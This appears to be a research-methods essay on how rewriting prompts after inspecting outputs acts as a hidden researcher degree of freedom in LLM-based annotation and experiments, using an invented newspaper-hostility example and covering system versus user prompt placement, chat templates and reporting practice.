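# Prompt Iteration as a Hidden Researcher Degree of Freedom in Studies That Use Large Language Models

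## What prompt iteration is and why it counts as a research decision

Prompt iteration is rewriting a prompt, the text a person sends to a large language model, after looking at what the model returned. Almost everyone who uses these models does it, and it does little harm in ordinary use, since the user wants a good answer and stops when they get one. But researchers use language models to label texts, stand in for survey respondents and grade the output of other models, and many also run experiments on the models themselves. In all of this work, the wording of the prompt can change the result. Yet a paper may present one prompt without acknowledging the dozens that came before it, as Vaccaro (2026) notes in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*.

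In an invented example, a researcher has 200 reader comments, 100 from each of two newspapers, and wants to know which newspaper attracts more hostility. Two assistants have agreed on a label for each comment, "hostile" or "not hostile". The researcher asks a language model to do the same job, and with the first prompt it matches the assistants' labels on 158 comments, an accuracy of 79%. Many of the errors are harmless sarcasm marked as hostile, so the researcher adds a sentence about sarcasm to the prompt. The next version misses politely worded threats, so the researcher adds a sentence about those too. After six rewrites, version seven matches 176 labels, or 88%, and the two newspapers differ in the way the researcher expected. The paper reports only version seven and its accuracy of 88%.

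The researcher has done nothing dishonest, and version seven may well be the best prompt. But every rewrite responded to these particular comments, and the rewrites did not affect both newspapers equally. If one readership is more sarcastic, the sentence about sarcasm lowers that newspaper's hostility count more than the other's. A researcher who expected the opposite difference might have corrected other errors first, or stopped at version four, and could have defended those choices too.

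A language model's output also depends on chance. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every word (strictly, every word fragment) that could come next, and samples one. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks something other than the most likely word. In the standard formula, a candidate with score *z* gets a probability proportional to exp(*z*/*T*), where *T* is the temperature. Suppose that at *T* = 1 the model labels a comment "hostile" with probability 0.6 and "not hostile" with probability 0.4. The same prompt will then return "not hostile" for that comment in about four runs out of ten. Halving the temperature changes the probabilities to roughly 0.69 and 0.31, and at temperatures close to zero the model picks "hostile" almost every time.

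Setting the temperature to zero used to be the obvious way to reduce this variation, but many current models no longer allow it. According to Nette's developer documentation page *Options and Reasoning Effort*, the newest Claude models and OpenAI's models from GPT-5.1 on reject the setting with an error, while Gemini silently ignores it. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, warns that it accepts a temperature for Claude Sonnet 5 but that the value has no effect. The developer Moonshot lists the temperature of at least one Kimi model as fixed. A researcher can therefore report a temperature of zero in good faith even though the model never applied it.

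### The model as object and as instrument

The newspaper study uses the model as an instrument, in place of a human annotator, to learn something about readers. Simulated survey respondents and LLM judges (models that grade or classify the outputs of other models) are also instruments. A biased result in such a study is a false statement about something outside the instrument, such as a difference in hostility that the readers do not show.

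Other studies measure the model itself. These include benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with known answers) and behaviour tests, which check, for example, whether a model flatters its users or refuses a dangerous request. If a researcher rewrites the prompt until the score rises or the behaviour appears, the published claim about the model is too broad. Readers will take a result that holds for one wording as a property of the model.

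The same experiment can be a study of the model or a way to study humans, depending on the question. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton (2023) put GPT-3 through classic experiments from behavioural economics and found, among other things, that the model favoured whichever budget option the prompt presented as the status quo. This is a finding about GPT-3, but Horton wanted an indirect way to study humans. For that purpose, it is only a prediction that experiments with people still have to confirm.

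In an annotation study, researchers can find errors by comparing the model's labels with human ones. A behaviour test often has no answer key, and Vaccaro argues that it also has no test set to hold out, because the experiment is itself the evaluation. That is somewhat too strong, since a researcher can write extra scenarios and keep them out of prompt development, but it is a fair description of common practice.

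Some researchers regard exploring prompts as good science. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) compares it to plant breeding, which produced systematic methods long before anyone understood genetics, and treats models' sensitivity to small changes in wording as a tool for finding out what drives their behaviour. This is persuasive for studies of the model itself, where it is worth knowing that a comma changes the answer. It is much less reassuring for someone who uses the model to measure newspaper readers, because the comma's effect is then measurement error. In both kinds of study, the argument supports reporting the exploration, which a paper that reports only one prompt fails to do.

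### Researcher degrees of freedom and forking paths

Psychologists had worked through a version of this problem a decade earlier. *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) introduced the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for the decisions researchers make during a study, such as whether to collect more data, which observations to exclude, which conditions to compare and which variables to control for. Researchers rarely settle all of these beforehand. More often they try several alternatives and report the one that "worked". In about 30 articles, Simmons and his colleagues found that researchers who discarded reaction times as "too fast" set the cut-off at 100, 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds, or at the fastest 2.5%. None of these cut-offs is wrong, so a researcher can justify any of them after the fact.

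To measure how much such freedoms inflate false positives, they simulated 15,000 studies on random data with no real effect. At the conventional threshold of *p* < .05, one test fixed in advance gives a false positive 5% of the time. Being free to choose between two outcome measures, or their average, was enough alone to raise that rate to 9.5%. Being free to drop one of three conditions alone raised it to 12.6%, and four such freedoms together raised it to 60.7%. They also ran an experiment with real students and "showed" that listening to "When I'm Sixty-Four" made people nearly a year and a half younger than listening to a control song (*p* = .040).

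They later called the practice p-hacking, which means selectively reporting data and analyses until something reaches significance (Nelson, Simmons and Simonsohn, 2017, *Psychology's Renaissance*). Nelson and colleagues think that researchers' file drawers contain mostly failed analyses of published studies, rather than the unpublished failed studies that an older account blamed for unreliable findings. Versions one to six of the newspaper prompt resemble those failed analyses.

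Simmons and colleagues mention several other freedoms they did not simulate. Deciding whether early data belonged to a pilot or to the experiment proper is one of them, and it closely resembles prompt iteration. In the newspaper study, the 200 comments served as pilot material for six rounds and then as the experiment's data.

None of this requires bad faith. Simmons and colleagues put it down to ambiguity about the right choice combined with a wish for a significant result. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, went further and argued that it does not even require trying many analyses. Write *y* for the data, *T* for the test and φ for the researcher's choices about coding, exclusions and comparisons. They distinguish four procedures:

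- *T*(*y*): the only test that was ever in question.
- *T*(*y*; φ): one test out of many possible ones, with the choice made in advance.
- *T*(*y*; φ(*y*)): one test, where different data would have led the researcher to a different one.
- *T*(*y*; φ_best(*y*)): many tests, of which the researcher reports the best.

Gelman and Loken believe that researchers typically follow the procedure with φ(*y*), running one test chosen in light of the data. When criticized, these researchers think they are being accused of running many tests, and truthfully reply that they ran one. That doesn't answer the criticism, because a *p*-value depends on what the researcher would have done with other data. Gelman and Loken give the example of a study of whether Democrats and Republicans do better on a mathematics test when its questions concern health care or the military. An effect only among men would fit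 the theory because men might be more ideological, and an effect only among women would fit because women might be more sensitive to context. Either result would suggest a reasonable test, so a researcher could run just one test and still have run a different one if the data had been different.

The same argument applies to prompts. If the researcher had rewritten the newspaper prompt just once, different errors in the first batch would still have led to a different rewrite, so the prompt would depend on the outputs even though the paper contains a single test. If the researcher had instead run seven versions and kept the one with the widest gap between the newspapers, that version would be φ_best. Actual prompt development probably falls between these two cases, since researchers try several versions but mostly judge them by reading outputs, without computing a *p*-value each time.

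Gelman and Loken also repeat a remark by the political scientist Macartan Humphreys and colleagues that applies to version seven. A researcher with several reasonable measures may be right that the one with the significant result is the least noisy, and still be wrong to draw conclusions from that measure alone. However, multiplicity matters little where real differences are large and measurement is precise, so the prompt can do little to bias the result on a task that a model gets right under any sensible wording.

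### How the idea reached language-model research

Horton raised the problem early, in a January 2023 paper. Its experiments cost about $50 in total, and Horton doubted that preregistration, the public filing of a research plan before data collection, would work when experiments cost so little. A registry works because experiments are expensive, and its benefit is hard to see when a new one costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Horton proposed instead that anyone should be able to rerun such a study at the push of a button and see whether slight differences in framing change the result.

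That first version did not use the phrase "prompt hack". A February 2026 revision, which Horton wrote with Filippas and Manning, has a section on how easy it is to "prompt hack" AI experiments by trying many prompts and reporting only the favourable results. It recommends that researchers publish all their simulation code and show their results under many variations of the prompt, including some they do not fully control, such as a translation into another language and back. The variations test directly whether a conclusion depends on the wording, although the researcher still decides which to run. Publishing the code does less to address prompt hacking, because the code shows how the final data were produced but leaves out discarded prompts unless someone kept them in the files.

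The term "prompt hacking" was in print by 2024. In *Risk or Chance?*, Kosch and Feger (2024) described "so-called" prompt hacking as the counterpart of p-hacking in human-computer interaction research, and suggested that the field examine whether preregistration and published prompt protocols would help. Later that year, Meredith Ringel Morris used the term for a broader set of habits in *Prompting Considered Harmful* (2024), an opinion piece in Communications of the ACM. Morris counts both unreported failed prompts and the failure to check whether a result holds with small rewordings, other models or a second run. Morris adds that researchers may do all this without being aware of it.

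Kosch and Feger (2025), in *Prompt-Hacking*, then coined the term "PARKing" for adjusting prompts to reach known outcomes, and advised against using language models for most data analysis. They based that advice largely on other objections, such as biased training data and unstable outputs, and prompt tuning alone would not justify it. These early papers argue by analogy, and none measured how often researchers tune prompts toward a result.

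In research, "prompt hacking" means changing prompts until the outputs support a desired conclusion, whereas in computer security it means writing inputs that trick a model into breaking its rules. "Prompt iteration" is a broader and more neutral term that includes rewrites that only fix the output format. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, use "LLM hacking" for any choice of model, prompt or settings that leads to a wrong scientific conclusion, intentionally or not. The term "prompt hacking" can suggest a conscious search. Gelman and Loken came to regret the terms "fishing" and "p-hacking" for this reason, because they lead people who did not search to think the problem does not affect them.

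### What prompts add to ordinary p-hacking

The most obvious difference is cost. Vaccaro compares three kinds of research. Studies with human participants leave many choices open, but recruitment, payment and ethics review make each new attempt expensive. Conventional benchmarks are cheap to rerun, but their fixed questions and metrics leave less to adjust. Experiments on AI agents also leave many choices open, and another attempt takes seconds and costs pennies. Vaccaro does not consider it misconduct to test fifteen prompts before settling on one. Readers should still know about all fifteen, because the researcher may have chosen the last one for producing the expected pattern.

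There is also no limit to the number of possible wordings. The 2011 simulations dealt with short lists of two outcome measures or three conditions, and statisticians can easily correct for those by dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests. Seven prompts would lower the threshold from .05 to about .007. But seven is only the number the researcher happened to write, and different outputs would have led to different prompts. Other settings multiply the possibilities. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligoric and Shah (2026) list decoding parameters (such as temperature) and output format alongside prompts as things a researcher can tune until the desired result appears.

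Finally, the prompt affects the data before any analysis begins. Baumann and colleagues treat this as the key distinction between p-hacking, which manipulates how researchers analyse their data, and LLM hacking, which shapes the data themselves. The distinction is real but less sharp than it sounds, because Simmons and colleagues already counted choices in data collection as researcher degrees of freedom. Andrew Gelman made the same point in the title of a 2018 blog post, *Forking paths come from choices in data processing and also from choices in analysis*. In one of Gelman and Loken's cases, a study of political attitudes, an effect became significant only after the researchers removed two items from a questionnaire.

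Still, removing two items leaves the other answers unchanged, whereas a new prompt can change every label in the data set. This makes the result harder to check. A sceptic who has the raw data of a conventional study can put back the excluded observations and unused measures, but one who has only the final labels of the newspaper study can just repeat the analysis and get the same answer. To learn more, the sceptic has to go back to the comments and try other prompts on the same model, and Horton pointed out that the provider has no obligation to keep that model available.

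## System prompts and user prompts in an API request

To label 200 comments, a researcher usually writes a script that sends them to the model one at a time through the provider's API (application programming interface), a channel for requests from one program to another. In the newspaper study, one request to an Anthropic model could look like this:

```json
{
  "model": "claude-sonnet-5",
  "max_tokens": 1000,
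  "system": "Answer 'hostile' if the comment insults or threatens anyone. Otherwise answer 'not hostile'.",
  "messages": [
    {"role": "user", "content": "Another brilliant column. Who ties his shoes for him?"}
  ]
}
```

The `system` field holds the system prompt, which gives standing instructions for the whole exchange. The message with the role `user` is the user prompt, which here contains only the comment. The script sends the request 200 times, changing only the comment each time. Longer conversations also contain messages with the role `assistant`, which hold the model's earlier replies.

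Other providers divide the request the same way but use different names. Google Cloud's code sample *Set system instructions to Multimodal AI Model* uses the fields `system_instruction` and `contents`. OpenAI's *prompt engineering* guide uses `instructions` and `input`, and the instructions take priority over the input. OpenAI also lets developers send instructions as a message with the role `developer`. It compares developer and user messages to a function and its arguments in a programming language.

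OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, ranks system messages above developer messages, which rank above user messages, according to a passage that a developer quotes in the forum thread *How to Effectively Use the "developer" Role in OpenAI Responses API?*. A paper that mentions a "system prompt" for an OpenAI model may therefore mean a developer message.

### How the fields become one sequence

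The model has no separate input for each field. Software on the provider's server, or on the researcher's own machine for an open model, joins the fields with a chat template, a short script that comes with the model:

1. The software puts the system prompt and the messages into one ordered list, each with its role.
2. The template wraps each message in markers that name the role and show where the message begins and ends.
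3. If the model can use tools, such as a file editor, the template adds their descriptions. In the Qwen and gpt-oss models that Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava tested for *Position, Role or Label?* (2026), these go into the system or developer message.
4. The template adds a marker that opens the model's own turn.
5. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and replaces each with a number. The model then generates its answer from this sequence.

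The model thus receives the rubric and the comment as parts of the same sequence, distinguished only by their markers and positions. Templates also differ in where they allow system messages. Qwen 3's template accepts one late in a conversation, while Qwen 3.5's rejects any that does not come first. Anthropic used to accept system instructions only in the top-level field. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages* describes a newer option to add a system message partway through a conversation, which applies from that point on. AWS's *Mid-conversation system messages* lists Claude Opus 4.8 and the Claude 5 family as supporting this option.

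Models learn what the markers mean by training on conversations in this format. A base model, which has only learned to continue text, has no chat template. *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation* (2025) had to define its own role delimiters to test base models.

Developers then train the model to favour the system prompt when the fields conflict. Wallace and colleagues proposed this "instruction hierarchy" in 2024, with system messages above user messages and user messages above the output of tools. They generated conflicting instructions and trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. Laddha and colleagues recount that later work trained the same ranking with reinforcement learning, and that OpenAI trained gpt-oss to rank system messages first, developer messages second and user messages third. Developers rarely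 disclose which system prompts they train on, according to *IHEval* (2025), a benchmark for the hierarchy. A researcher can learn from the documentation which field should take priority in a conflict, but not how much weight the model gives a rubric when no other instruction contradicts it.

Training may also teach models to rely on where text appears, as well as on its role. *The Illusion of Role Separation* (2025) trained models on system prompts that contained only a key instruction, then inserted harmless extra text. Placing that text before the key instruction severely weakened the models' ability to keep system and user text apart, while placing it after did much less damage. The models had apparently learned to rely partly on text near the start of the input. So an annotator who opens the system prompt with a persona, such as "You are an expert in online harassment", also pushes the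 rubric further from the start.

### Text the researcher did not write

A model may receive a system prompt even when the request leaves it out. If a conversation for Qwen2.5 does not begin with a system message, the chat template inserts one telling the model that it is Qwen, a helpful assistant created by Alibaba Cloud. If the system message is blank, the template leaves it blank. Llama 3.2's template writes the current date into the system message, so the same script can produce slightly different input on different days.

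Researchers also mean different things by a baseline without special instructions. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) omitted the system message. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) used "You are a helpful assistant." *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists the system prompt in its baselines as empty, and one of the models it tested was Qwen2.5-7B, for which a blank system message and a missing one produce different inputs.

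*Minimum Reporting Items for Clear Evaluation of Accuracy Reports*, a checklist for medical studies (Park, Suh and colleagues, 2025), warns that chat apps such as ChatGPT may have hidden system prompts and a memory that lasts between sessions, often to personalize answers. The company can change both without notice. It can also change the model, so an app that offered "gpt-4o" could have been running any of several dated versions. Two people who type the same question into the same app on the same day may therefore send the model different text.

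Park and colleagues describe API access as transparent and controllable by comparison, which is true of the fields the researcher fills in. However, only a local model lets the researcher print the entire sequence. Laddha and colleagues point out that hosted models also come with system prompts and input processing that users cannot see, and they ran open models on their own hardware for that reason.

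A chat app also includes earlier messages from the session in the model's input. If the researcher pastes the comments into one conversation, the input for comment 57 includes the previous 56 comments and the model's answers to them, so the label can depend on the order of the comments. API calls are independent unless the script includes earlier exchanges. Park and colleagues recommend a separate call for each question unless the study is about dialogue.

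A script that does continue a conversation can lose its instructions. OpenAI warns that `instructions` apply only to the current request. When a later request refers to an earlier response by its ID, the model receives the earlier messages but not their instructions. A researcher who sent the rubric once in `instructions` and then continued in this way would have labelled only the first of 200 comments with the rubric.

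### The same words in four configurations

Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, recommend putting the context, the task and the expected output in the system prompt and only the text to be labelled in the user prompt. They suggest a persona as one of several simple ways to improve the labels. This is a sensible convention, but the API does not enforce it, and a rubric works in either field. The newspaper study could use any of these configurations:

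| Configuration | System prompt | User prompt |
|---|---|---|
| A | Rubric | Comment |
| B | Persona, then rubric | Comment |
| C | Empty | Rubric, then comment |
| D | Persona | Rubric, then comment |

The rubric has the same wording in all four rows, and so does the persona where there is one. Even if the paper prints the rubric and mentions the persona, readers cannot tell whether the study used B or D. Combining the four rows with the seven versions of the rubric from the newspaper example would give 28 configurations, even if the researcher never changed the temperature or put the comment before the rubric.

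The system prompt and the user prompt are separate degrees of freedom because a researcher can change one without the other, with a good reason each time. The researcher may put the rubric in the system prompt because a methods guide recommends it, then move it to the user prompt because the model didn't seem to follow it there. They may add a persona because experts label more carefully, then remove it because it made the labels too strict. A record of only the rubric's wording would show none of these changes.

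Such changes can affect the result without making the model better at the task. The 2026 study that omitted the system message in its baseline compared that baseline with 72 system prompts. Its main finding, given in its title, is that system prompts affect response bias more than discriminability. Response bias is how readily a model gives one answer rather than the other, and discriminability is how well it tells two kinds of case apart. That study was about safety, but the same distinction applies to annotation. A stern persona could make the model call more comments hostile, especially in the newspaper with more borderline comments, without making it better at telling sarcasm from hostility.

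### Follow-up messages to selected items

A rewritten rubric can bias the labels in favour of one newspaper, but the researcher can at least apply it to all 200 comments. If the researcher instead sends follow-up messages only where the label looked wrong, only those comments can get a new label.

In a hypothetical example, the model labels 40 of the 100 comments from each newspaper, the Courier and the Herald, as hostile. Asking "Are you sure?" makes it reverse a label 30% of the time, whether or not the label was correct. The researcher expects the Courier to be more hostile, rereads its comments, finds 20 non-hostile labels that seem wrong, and asks the model about those again. On average, six change to "hostile", which gives the Courier 46 hostile comments while the Herald still has 40. This difference comes entirely from the researcher's choice of which comments to ask about again. If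 the researcher had asked again about all 200, each newspaper would on average have lost 12 hostile labels and gained 18, leaving both at 46.

The role used to send the follow-up makes no difference. On Claude models that accept system messages in mid-conversation, the researcher could even send it with the authority of a system instruction. An edit to the system prompt also doesn't automatically apply to every item, because each API request includes its own copy. A researcher who improves the rubric after comment 120 and continues from there has measured the first 120 comments with one instrument and the last 80 with another. To treat the items equally, the researcher has to rerun all of them with the new version.

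### Experiments on placement

Neumann and colleagues tested two models each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all from 2024. They told each model that it was talking to a member of one of 50 demographic groups, such as socialists or Christians, and asked it to write 200 words about each of the 50. They put the information about the audience in either the system prompt or the user prompt. A classifier then scored how negative each description was. The bias for group *j* is the gap between its most and least negative descriptions, maxᵢ *s*ᵢⱼ − minᵢ *s*ᵢⱼ, where *s*ᵢⱼ is the score for the description written for audience *i*. For five of the six models, the average bias over all groups was larger when the audience was in the system prompt, by 0.062 (Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B) to 0.335 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet). GPT-4o-mini showed practically no difference (−0.003).

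But the wording changed along with the placement. The user prompt only stated the identity ("I am" followed by the group), whereas the system prompt also told the model to answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity". When Claude 3.5 Sonnet then described centrists to a socialist as defenders of an unjust status quo, it may have been following that instruction. The experiment shows that two natural ways of supplying the same fact can lead to very different answers, but it doesn't show how much of the difference is due to placement.

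The same researchers also had the models rank four cases by priority in each of 40 scenarios, such as organ transplants. An identity in the system prompt moved the rankings further from the baseline than one in the user prompt for every model except Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the prompt only hinted at the identity through tastes and habits, placing the hints in the user prompt moved the rankings further for the larger models.

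*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) made a cleaner comparison by putting an identical block of rules either in the system prompt or in the user prompt, ahead of the task. Five models wrote short essays under 10 to 160 rules that a program could check, such as words to include or avoid. With 160 rules, moving them to the user prompt raised the share that the model followed by 6.6 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5.1 points for a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model. It lowered the share by 8.7 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 1.8 points for a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, and had no clear effect on Claude Sonnet 5. The 1.8-point drop deserves little weight because 160 checks on the same essay are not independent.

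Few annotation rubrics have close to 160 rules, so the effect on an ordinary rubric could well be smaller. The more useful result is that the better field differs between models. A researcher therefore cannot look up which field is better or correct for using the worse one, and has to try both on the model in question, for example as one dimension of a specification curve (a display of the result under every defensible configuration).

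In other experiments, the system prompt and user prompt contradict each other. Geng and colleagues combined 100 writing tasks with six pairs of incompatible demands, such as at least ten sentences in the system prompt and fewer than five in the user prompt. Six models from 2024 met a single demand 74.8 to 90.8% of the time. When the demands conflicted, the models followed the system prompt in only 9.6 to 45.8% of cases on average, depending on the model.

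Geng and colleagues then added a sentence stating which demand should take priority, and found that its placement mattered little. Claude 3.5 Sonnet obeyed the priority demand 44.3% of the time with the sentence in the system prompt and 45.0% with it in the user prompt. Labelling the demands as "Constraint 1" and so on raised these figures to 76.8% and 77.7%. Placement mattered more for some of the other models. With labelled demands, obedience was about 15 percentage points higher for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B when the sentence was in the user prompt, and about 10 points higher for GPT-4o-mini.

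Laddha and colleagues tested whether the role itself has any effect. They put the same instruction first in the conversation, either as a real system message (a developer message for gpt-oss) or as a user message labelled as the operator's policy, and then contradicted it. When the task was to call a tool or write a file, all 14 models followed the original instruction less often when it came in the system message, by 6 to 49 percentage points. The role may not be the cause, though, because the templates put the tool descriptions in the same message. No model showed this drop in formatting tasks, which involve no tools and are closer to annotation, and the two gpt-oss models followed the instruction 11 to 14 points more often when it came in the developer message.

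The order of instructions had a more consistent effect. When two conflicting instructions were in the same message, the models that followed either one chose the earlier one in 72 to 95% of cases. If a rubric has two rules that conflict on sarcastic threats, swapping their order alone may therefore change the labels.

In one experiment, an AI agent seemed to do better with guidelines in the system prompt than in the user prompt. In *SCOPE* (2025), the agent answered questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web browsing and other tools, using guidelines drawn from its earlier work. It answered 46.06% correctly with the guidelines in the system prompt, 41.21% with them in the user prompt, 35.76% with them split between the two, and 32.73% without the method. The researchers suggest that the agent follows guidelines in the user prompt too strictly and stops too early. However, the percentages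 correspond to 165 questions, so the difference between the system and user prompts is only eight questions, which could be due to chance.

Changing the system prompt can also do very little. *Are Large Language Models the future crowd workers of Linguistics?* (2025) describes a replication that changed only the system message, telling GPT-4o-mini to perform its role carefully and be the best informant it could. The model's accuracy stayed high at 0.98, with 0.94 in the weakest of four conditions, in line with the earlier run. Only the score on filler sentences (items included to disguise the purpose of the test) changed noticeably, rising by 0.06. A small effect is expected when the model already does a task almost perfectly, because there are few wrong answers left to correct.

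### What to record for each field

*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) is a good example of how to report system prompts. It prints them word for word and discloses that an earlier version lacked some spaces and did not state a probability of 50% explicitly. It also says which analyses used that version. Missing spaces are worth reporting because they change the tokens that the model receives.

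For a study like the newspaper example, the record should cover:

- **The system prompt:** its exact text, the role or field that carried it (`system`, `developer` or `instructions`), and whether every item received the same version.
- **The user prompt:** the template with the place where the item goes, the order of rubric and item, and the final text sent for each item.
- **The exchange:** whether each item had its own call or shared a conversation, which earlier messages each request contained, and which items received a follow-up. The GUIDE-LLM checklist likewise asks about system-wide instructions and retained session state.
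- **The access route:** API, local model or chat app, with the date. For a chat app, this includes the memory and personalization settings and a statement that the company's own system prompt is unknown.

A researcher who used no system prompt should report that, and whether they omitted the message or sent a blank one. For an open model, the researcher can also save one complete input after applying the chat template, to show whether the template inserted a default system prompt.

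## How inspecting outputs steers a prompt toward an expected result

Researchers refine a prompt by running it, reading some of the outputs, deciding which are wrong, editing the wording, and running it again until they decide to stop. Each step involves a choice, and a researcher who hopes for a particular result can favor it in each choice without noticing.

### The refinement loop

A researcher can check every label when there are 200 comments, but with 20,000 they have to choose which to read, and that choice limits the errors they can find. Version one of the newspaper prompt made 42 errors. Suppose it marked 24 harmless comments as hostile and missed 18 hostile ones. A researcher who reads only the comments labelled "hostile", because they seem more interesting, will find the 24 false alarms and none of the 18 misses. Every edit will then make the model less likely to call a comment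 hostile. Reading only the comments labelled "not hostile" would have led to edits that made the model more likely to do so.

The researcher then has to decide which labels are errors. In the newspaper study, the assistants' labels provide a standard, although the researcher can still conclude that the assistants got a comment wrong. Without such labels, the researcher has to rely on their own judgment, and they are less likely to judge a label wrong if it fits the hypothesis.

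Checking surprising answers more closely than welcome ones can create a difference where none exists, even if every correction is right. Suppose a model labels 100 comments from each of two newspapers, the Courier and the Herald. In each newspaper, it misses 10 hostile comments and labels 10 harmless ones "hostile". Its accuracy is 80%, but both hostility counts are correct because the errors cancel out. The researcher expects the Courier to be more hostile, and therefore rereads the Courier comments labelled "not hostile" and the Herald comments labelled "hostile". The model has missed 10 politely worded threats in the Courier and labelled 10 sarcastic jokes in the Herald "hostile". The researcher adds a sentence about each kind of error to the rubric, and the next version gets all 20 comments right. If the Herald has no polite threats and the Courier has no sarcasm, no other labels change.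 Accuracy rises to 90%, but the Courier's count is now 10 too high and the Herald's is 10 too low, which adds 20 percentage points to the difference between them.

This would look like progress in a paper that reported only accuracy. Reporting misses and false alarms separately for each newspaper would expose the problem. Hiding the newspaper's name while reading the outputs would probably have prevented it, because the researcher would not have known which labels were surprising.

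The researcher can also try to fix any one error in several ways. To catch the polite threats, the researcher could add a rule, paste in an example or define hostility more broadly, and each edit would change a different set of other labels. Labels can also change by chance when the prompt is rerun, so a useless edit can look helpful.

Finally, the researcher has to decide when to stop. They have a good reason to finish if version seven shows the expected difference and to look for more errors if it shows none, so disappointing results go through more rounds of correction than welcome ones. Fixing a target accuracy in advance is safer, because the decision to stop no longer depends on the difference between the newspapers. It still tends to overstate the prompt's accuracy, since a lucky run can reach the target.

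### Repairs that do not depend on the answer

Some changes carry little of this risk. If the model returns a paragraph where the script expects one word, or reaches the output limit mid-sentence, the researcher can fix the problem without knowing whether the answer was "hostile". A useful test for any change is whether the researcher could have decided on it without knowing what the model answered.

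Poser, Klimas and colleagues (2026), in *Improving reliability and accuracy of structured data extraction*, describe several such repairs. They used language models to turn 30 reports on multiple sclerosis outpatients into spreadsheet data. With the first prompt, the 30 outputs contained 113 misnamed columns and 18 missing ones. When they told the model to keep to the structure, those counts rose to 147 and 21. They then switched to the providers' structured output function, which forces answers into a preset format, and these errors disappeared.

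But a format can also affect the answer. The same team limited some answers to a fixed list of options, which produces cleaner data but leaves the model no correct choice if the list omits the right answer.

Retries raise a similar problem. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the strictest rule, which allowed one attempt per API call and no automatic retries, to avoid selection bias. Resending a request after a lost connection would be harmless, but resending it because the answer looked odd would produce a second answer only where the researcher disliked the first.

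A broken format is also easier to notice than a wrong answer. In *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding*, Galiani, López and Sosa (2026) distinguish loud failures, where a script does not run or does not return every result, from silent ones, where it runs and returns a wrong value. Using an AI agent instead of a chatbot removed almost all the loud failures but only about half of the silent ones. Similarly, an annotation prompt can produce 200 correctly formatted labels, many of which are wrong.

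How a researcher handles refusals and "unclear" labels can change the result as well as repair the output. Suppose 40 of the 100 comments from each newspaper are hostile, and the model refuses to label 10 of the hostile comments from the Courier and 2 of those from the Herald. Leaving out the refusals gives hostility rates of 30 in 90 (33%) for the Courier and 38 in 98 (39%) for the Herald, although the true rates are equal. The researcher could instead tell the model that the task is for research and that it must label everything. This may end the refusals, but it may also change the labels of comments the model had already labeled.

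An "unclear" label may be the correct answer for an ambiguous comment. If the researcher removes that option, the labels for these comments depend on which answer the model tends to favor. It is better to choose a rule before comparing the newspapers, apply it to every comment and report how many it affected. Researchers can also show the result under both extremes. In the example, counting all refusals as hostile gives 40 against 40, and counting them as not hostile gives 30 against 38, so the apparent difference comes from how refusals are counted.

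### Criteria drift

Reading outputs can also change the researcher's idea of a correct answer. Shankar and colleagues called this "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), a study of people setting up automatic checks on model outputs. The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs but found out what their criteria were only by grading. Five wanted to add criteria when they saw new types of bad output. One participant could refine a criterion only after grading several outputs.

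This can improve the researcher's understanding. Few people can define hostility well before they have read some comments, and the researcher may reasonably decide after 50 of them that mocking a columnist counts. But the assistants labelled the comments under the old definition, so they would have to relabel them, preferably without seeing the model's answers. The study would then measure something slightly different from what the researcher originally planned.

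The new criterion may also just describe the outputs the researcher happened to see. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found that people added and refined criteria after evaluating outputs, and asked how much of this was genuine drift and how much was a response to those particular outputs. In the preliminary study for *ValiAssist* (2026), a tool for checking AI-written feedback on students' code, instructors could not tell whether a criterion drawn from one case would work for others, and hesitated to apply it widely. They were right to hesitate, and the obvious test is to try the criterion on outputs that played no part in suggesting it.

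A researcher can also set the correct answers first and then change only the method. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents build financial spreadsheets, uses an LLM judge with 109 criteria. For each criterion, the researchers made one spreadsheet that met it and one that violated it, and they ran the judge three times on each of the 218 examples. After initial runs, they refined the setup to get consistent grades, for instance by changing which file contents the judge received. Setting the answers in advance kept the standard from drifting during these changes. However, the researchers designed the violations to be unambiguous, so good results on them are weak evidence of how the judge handles borderline cases.

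### Two medical examples

Two studies of medical records show how much depends on which reports researchers use for which purpose. *Information Extraction from Lumbar Spine MRI Radiology Reports Using GPT4* (Ziegeler, Kreutzinger et al., 2025) extracted findings from radiologists' reports on patients with chronic back pain. The other is the multiple sclerosis study by Poser and colleagues.

| | Spine MRI study | Multiple sclerosis study |
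|---|---|---|
| Reports used to refine the prompt | 10 | 30 |
| Reports used for the final score | 230 others | The same 30 |
| Human reference | Two radiologists working independently, with a third settling disagreements | A group decision, after specialists had seen the models' first answers |
| Main result | Mean F1 score of 0.96 | "True-error rate" of 1.48% |

In the spine study, the researchers revised their prompts until the model agreed with human readers on more than 90% of the information in the ten sample reports. They noticed that the model took "no significant stenosis" to mean that the patient had stenosis, a narrowing in the spine, so they deleted the word "significant" from all reports. A change based on ten reports could easily have made the model less accurate on others, but the researchers could check for this using the other 230. The F1 score, which combines missed findings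 and false alarms on a scale from 0 to 1, measures performance on reports that did not shape the prompt.

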